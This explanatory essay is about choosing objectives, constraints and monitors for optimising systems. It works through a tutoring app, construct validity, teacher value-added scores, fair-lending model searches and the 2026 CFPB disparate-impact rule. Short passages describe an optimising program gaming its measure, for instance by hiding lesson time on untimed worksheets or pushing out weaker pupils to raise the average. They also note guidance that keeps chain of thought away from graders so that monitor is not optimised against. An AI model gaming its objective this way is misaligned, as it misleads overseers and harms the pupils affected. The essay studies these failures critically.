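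Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can form an independent view. Analysts could write down their preferred measure and their reasons before they consult an agent. The trial suggests that many would still change their minds, but a colleague could then see the change and ask why. Analysts could also have the agent argue for both options, since people who hear a strong case for only one give the other little attention. There is little evidence yet that either precaution works, and a colleague who uses the same agent may have absorbed the same arguments.

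A more promising use of automation is to work out the consequences of every choice. The farming task involved four decisions with two options each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses. An agent could run them all in little more time than it takes to run one. If the programme passed the threshold in all 16, the cooperative could expand it without settling which measure is best. If it passed only when the analysis used yield per hectare, the cooperative would know that it had to decide whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

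Like sensitivity analysis, this would miss any effect that nobody had listed, such as extra pesticide polluting a neighbouring village's water. Language models can suggest additions, and one trained on a wide range of text may suggest pollution when an economist does not. But people who live with the results often know things that no data set contains, and organisations will learn them only by asking. A real cooperative could ask its members whether land or money is scarcer on their farms, and ask its neighbours what has happened to their wells.

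## Which measures may a system be given as its objective?

An organisation that has listed its measures and consulted the people affected still has to decide how to use each one. A measure can be an objective, which the system pushes as far as it can, a constraint, which the system must keep within a limit, or a monitor, which people watch but never optimise. These roles put a measure under different amounts of optimisation pressure, so a measure that works well in one role may do harm in another.

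### Objectives, constraints and monitors

The developer of an app that teaches mathematics to schoolchildren could have it maximise the time pupils spend using it, their scores on a test at the end of each lesson, or how much they remember a month later. The table gives invented averages for five ways of teaching the same topic.

| Lesson plan | Minutes a day | Test score | Recall after a month |
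|---|---|---|---|
| Current lessons | 25 | 60 | 45 |
| Games with daily streaks | 150 | 55 | 35 |
| Drilling on test questions | 35 | 90 | 40 |
| Short spaced review | 30 | 75 | 65 |
| Long spaced review | 120 | 80 | 70 |

A program that maximised time would choose the games, which teach less than the current lessons. One that maximised test scores would choose drilling, and pupils would remember less than they do now. One that maximised recall would choose the long review, which takes 90 more minutes a day than the short one and adds only five points.

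Time is more useful as a constraint. If the developer limits lessons to 40 minutes a day and maximises recall, the program will choose the short review. To set that limit, the developer only has to judge how much time is too much. The developer could instead subtract a penalty for each minute, but would need to know the right penalty. At 0.1 points a minute, the short review scores 62 and the long review 58, but at 0.05 points, the short review scores 63.5 and the long review 64.

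A constraint still rewards distorting the measure it limits when it prevents a higher score. More practice would raise recall, so the program can score higher by making lessons look shorter, for example by setting worksheets on paper that the app doesn't time. In well-behaved problems, a limit on time *T* has the same effect as subtracting a penalty λ*T* from the objective, where λ is how much the score would rise if the developer allowed one more minute. If the limit isn't holding the score down, λ is zero and distorting the record wouldn't raise the score.

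The developer might also survey pupils about whether they enjoy mathematics and keep the answers away from the program. The program isn't rewarded for influencing the survey, so a fall in reported enjoyment is more likely to be real. But if the developer tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best survey results, the survey has become an objective. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines protect this kind of monitor by recommending that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought (its step-by-step reasoning) during reinforcement learning.

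### Whether the measure captures learning

A measure that fails to capture the construct is a poor choice for any role. Jacobs and Wallach divide the checks into reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. In their simplest example, the *n*th measurement of a person's height is

*ĥ*ₙ = *h* + εₙ,

where *h* is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements will be close to *h*. If the ruler is too short, more measurements won't help. Similarly, the developer can average out lucky guesses by setting more questions, but that won't correct a test on the wrong material. The distinction also applies when a language model marks pupils' written answers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine such AI judges.

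Many American school districts measure teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One widely used system, EVAAS, models a pupil's score as the district or state average plus the effects of current and past teachers, weighted by each one's share of the teaching. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model of this general type scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

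Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies them to the test at the end of each lesson.

| Aspect | What the developer should find out | How it applies to the lesson test |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Pupils who know the topic should usually score higher |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing irrelevant | The test misses whatever pupils forget the next week |
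| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with established measures of the same thing | Scores should roughly match those on a respected independent exam |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it picks up something else | Scores may partly reflect reading speed |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related outcomes that it doesn't include | High scorers should cope better with the next topic |
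| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports what researchers already believe about the construct | Spaced practice should beat cramming, but the test may favour cramming |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure | Teachers and programs may teach only what the test covers |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so these checks don't give a simple pass or fail. Agreement between measures can also be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other tools that use arrests to represent crime, because they share the same flaw. Agreement between the tutoring program's test and a second test with the same style of questions would be equally weak evidence that the first test is valid.

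A measure can be accurate and still have bad consequences. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets a worktop's height by a person's standing height. The measurement may be perfect, but the worktop is useless to someone who uses a wheelchair. When districts used value-added scores to decide teachers' jobs, some schools manipulated the scores and some teachers narrowed their lessons to the test.

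Recall after a month is a better measure than the lesson test on content, because lasting knowledge is closer to what most people mean by learning. It still leaves out a lot, since a pupil may remember how to divide fractions without understanding why the method works or when to use it.

### What the program could do to raise the score

Evidence that a measure is valid usually comes from ordinary lessons, and a program that maximises the measure will change those lessons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features gives the developer a second test, which is to list everything the program could sacrifice without lowering its score. If the measure is recall, the list includes free time, curiosity, other school subjects and the pupils themselves.

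Suppose that 70 of 100 pupils have an average recall score of 74 and the other 30 average 44, so the overall average is 65. If the lessons discourage those 30 and they leave, the average rises to 74, although nobody remembers any more than before. The developer could count each pupil who leaves as a zero. The average would then fall to 51.8 if they left, so optimising it would favour keeping them. It would also favour keeping a child who would do better with a human tutor.

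To apply Neth's condition of Actual Balance, parents need only decide whether their child would be worse off than now if the child remembered everything but had no free evenings. If so, free time needs protection before the program starts to maximise recall.

The developer should also test whether the measure still tracks learning when a system optimises it. In ordinary lessons, pupils who spend longer in the app probably do learn more, but the results of Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that streaks and prizes could break that link. The developer could train trial versions to pursue the measure with increasing strength and use an exam that somebody else wrote to check how much pupils learn from each one. Pan and colleagues found sudden failures in larger models, so the developer should repeat the trial after every upgrade.

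Another test is whether the errors differ between groups, as they did when cost stood in for medical need. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. An analyst who assumed such errors cancel out would exaggerate the height difference between men and women. In the tutoring program, word problems in English might underestimate what a child still learning English remembers. The program would then make that child repeat topics they already know.

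As with biased arrest records, finding this error would take another measure, such as an oral test in the child's first language. Jacobs and Wallach cite evidence that EVAAS value-added scores were consistently lower for teachers in schools with more poor pupils, non-white pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. They think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities than that good teachers avoid those schools.

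Even a good measure can reveal harm too late. If the program changes its lessons every week, it will make several more changes before the first recall results arrive, so the developer should change the lessons less often. Figures for time in the app arrive immediately, but they keep rising as pupils learn less.

The last test is whether the people affected can contest the measure. Wang and colleagues think predictive systems rarely allow this. Many teachers had no way to challenge decisions based on their value-added scores. A pupil who thinks an answer deserved more marks can ask to have it re-marked, but this doesn't help a parent who thinks the program should give confidence as much weight as recall. That parent disagrees with the objective itself and needs a way to get it changed.

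Jacobs and Wallach argue that people often mistake disagreements about values for technical ones. In the dispute over COMPAS, critics wanted similar error rates for black and white defendants, while its developer wanted a high score to mean the same probability of reoffending for both groups. These are different ideas of fairness, and debating them as formulas makes the choice harder to follow for defendants, who have the most at stake.

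### Where the four views part over the tutor

None of the four views gives a good reason to maximise time in the app, unless the real aim is to sell advertising. They differ more on recall.

For someone who thinks framing is a value judgement, good test results alone cannot justify choosing recall. The developer should say openly that recall will take priority over goals such as enjoyment, and give pupils, parents and teachers a say in that decision.

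People who want to add values later can ask the developer to predict time, test scores and recall for every lesson plan, and let each school choose. This works well if a teacher picks one plan for the term. It is harder if the program selects thousands of exercises a day, because the program needs built-in weights for the outcomes.

An engineer might see the test score as a specification error and correct it by using recall instead. The engineer would then keep the program close to ordinary lessons and update the objective when teachers report a failure. Critics of maximising would let a school use recall to compare lesson plans at the end of term, but wouldn't let the program pursue it without limit. They would also worry about value capture if pupils saw the score.

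The engineer has the stronger case when the program only chooses the next exercise, because a teacher can correct a bad choice the following day and a daily time limit protects the most obvious feature left out of the objective. The critics are more persuasive if the program also decides who enters an advanced class. A mistake there could affect a child for years, so Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of justification on the developer.

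### Credit discrimination and the search for alternatives

Under US law, a lending practice that treats everyone alike on its face can still be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but may have to replace it if an alternative would meet that need with less harm. Lenders therefore have a reason to compare different targets for a system before choosing one.

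Black and colleagues describe a case in which the civil rights group NAACP was concerned that the lender Upstart used information about education, such as which college an applicant had attended. In 2020 the two agreed to an investigation by the law firm Relman Colfax. The firm found a legally relevant gap between the approval rates of black and white applicants, then looked for a less discriminatory model that performed as well.

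The investigators would not use methods that adjust a model by race during training, partly because those methods might break the law. They trained models on many combinations of inputs and compared the gap in approval rates that each produced. They found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate. Relman Colfax argued that the loss was small enough for the two models to count as equivalent, but there was no settled rule on how much accuracy a lender must give up. By then, Upstart had updated its model.

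Suppose a lender's current model approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of black applicants, while an alternative approves 58 and 47 per cent. If the alternative correctly predicts repayment for 77 per cent of applicants instead of 78, someone has to decide whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable. Choosing the objective then means deciding how much profit to give up for more equal access.

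Black and colleagues criticise the Upstart search as slow and limited to the inputs. They say the investigators might have found a better model faster if they had also examined other choices, such as the target. This seems right, since the health-cost case showed how much changing the target can change who receives help.

Federal regulators have since removed much of the pressure to search for alternatives. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB argued that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits doesn't cover unintended effects. It also argued that the old approach could push lenders into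 balancing outcomes by race, which might be unconstitutional. A lender can still break the rule by using neutral criteria that it intends to stand in for a protected trait.

The rule took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which welcomes the rule, argues that lenders used to face uncertainty even when they had not discriminated intentionally. It also notes that the rule does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims, so borrowers can still bring them over mortgages. The rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance, including the kind of lending Passi and Barocas studied.

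Other parts of the federal government have moved the same way. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* quotes an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. But the courts have not settled the matter. A federal appeals court recently allowed a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union to proceed.

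On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn parts of the CFPB's rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them, presents their argument that the old protections reduced discrimination that still persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based products.

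Whatever the courts decide about the wording of the Act, a test of intent is a poor way to find harmful proxies. The developer of the health algorithm did not have to intend harm to black patients for the algorithm to cause it. A lender that uses late payments as a proxy could make the same kind of mistake. Disparate-impact law can catch such a mistake only if it falls more heavily on a protected group, so it would not help if borrowers of all races were equally likely to skip meals to pay on time.

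### Limits on engagement

In 2024, New York and California passed laws against giving minors "addictive" social media feeds without a parent's consent. The laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user to select posts, so they restrict the data behind a feed more directly than its objective. A feed personalised to help children learn could need consent, while one that ranked posts by their popularity with the general public might not.

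Companies can also rule out an objective themselves. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. The company says that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

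OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Its statement doesn't rule out also using return visits to choose between versions. Return visits have some of the same weaknesses as time in the app. A pupil may return every day because the program explains mathematics well, or because it always supplies the answer and the pupil has never learned to work alone.

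After the GPT-4o episode, the company also said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. More than 90 physicians helped write rubrics for evaluating complex conversations. Expert rubrics may capture a person's needs better than a count of visits does, but they need the same tests as any other measure before a model trains on them.

Voluntary promises are easy to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds, with some citing competitors' behaviour. Those pledges did not concern engagement, but a promise to ignore time spent could come under similar pressure if a rival gained users by maximising it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept such a promise unless they could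 see how it trains its models and chooses between versions.

### Giving other people a say

Several organisations have proposed procedures for involving the public before a developer fixes the objective. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) designed one for the Council of Europe. A project team first describes the planned system, the people it could affect and the rights at risk. The team then answers a set of questions to produce a provisional estimate of the risk, which helps determine how much consultation the project needs.

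The team then analyses who has a stake, considers how its own background might limit its view, and decides what the consultation is for and how to run it. The people affected help assess possible harms and plan how to reduce them, and the team returns to these questions as the system changes. The framework's main advantage is that it starts at the planning stage. By the time a tutoring program is ready for schools, parents may be able to change its time limit but not the years of data its developer has collected to predict test scores.

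Leslie and colleagues offer a procedure but no evidence that projects following it choose different objectives. Public consultation can leave a decision almost unchanged. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposed credit rule, yet the final version differed little from the proposal. Inviting comments therefore doesn't give the public control over the result, though the number of comments doesn't show that the CFPB was wrong.

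Outsiders have had more influence when they could examine the data. Obermeyer and colleagues did so before the health algorithm's manufacturer worked with them on a better target. At Upstart, a formal agreement let investigators test alternatives, but they finished too late to change the model they had studied. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that access to data and a company's willingness to act matter more than the number of people consulted.

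Publishing an objective can help outsiders notice when a company departs from it. OpenAI's published principles did not prevent the GPT-4o update, but critics could judge the update against them. The company also has to make clear what the system may trade away. Suppose the tutoring company announced that its program maximises recall plus 0.1 times the minutes spent in the app. Few parents would object to this formula, but more might if the company told them that it values ten extra minutes of their child's evening as much as one more point of recall. A school could then refuse to renew its contract until the company removed the minutes from the objective.
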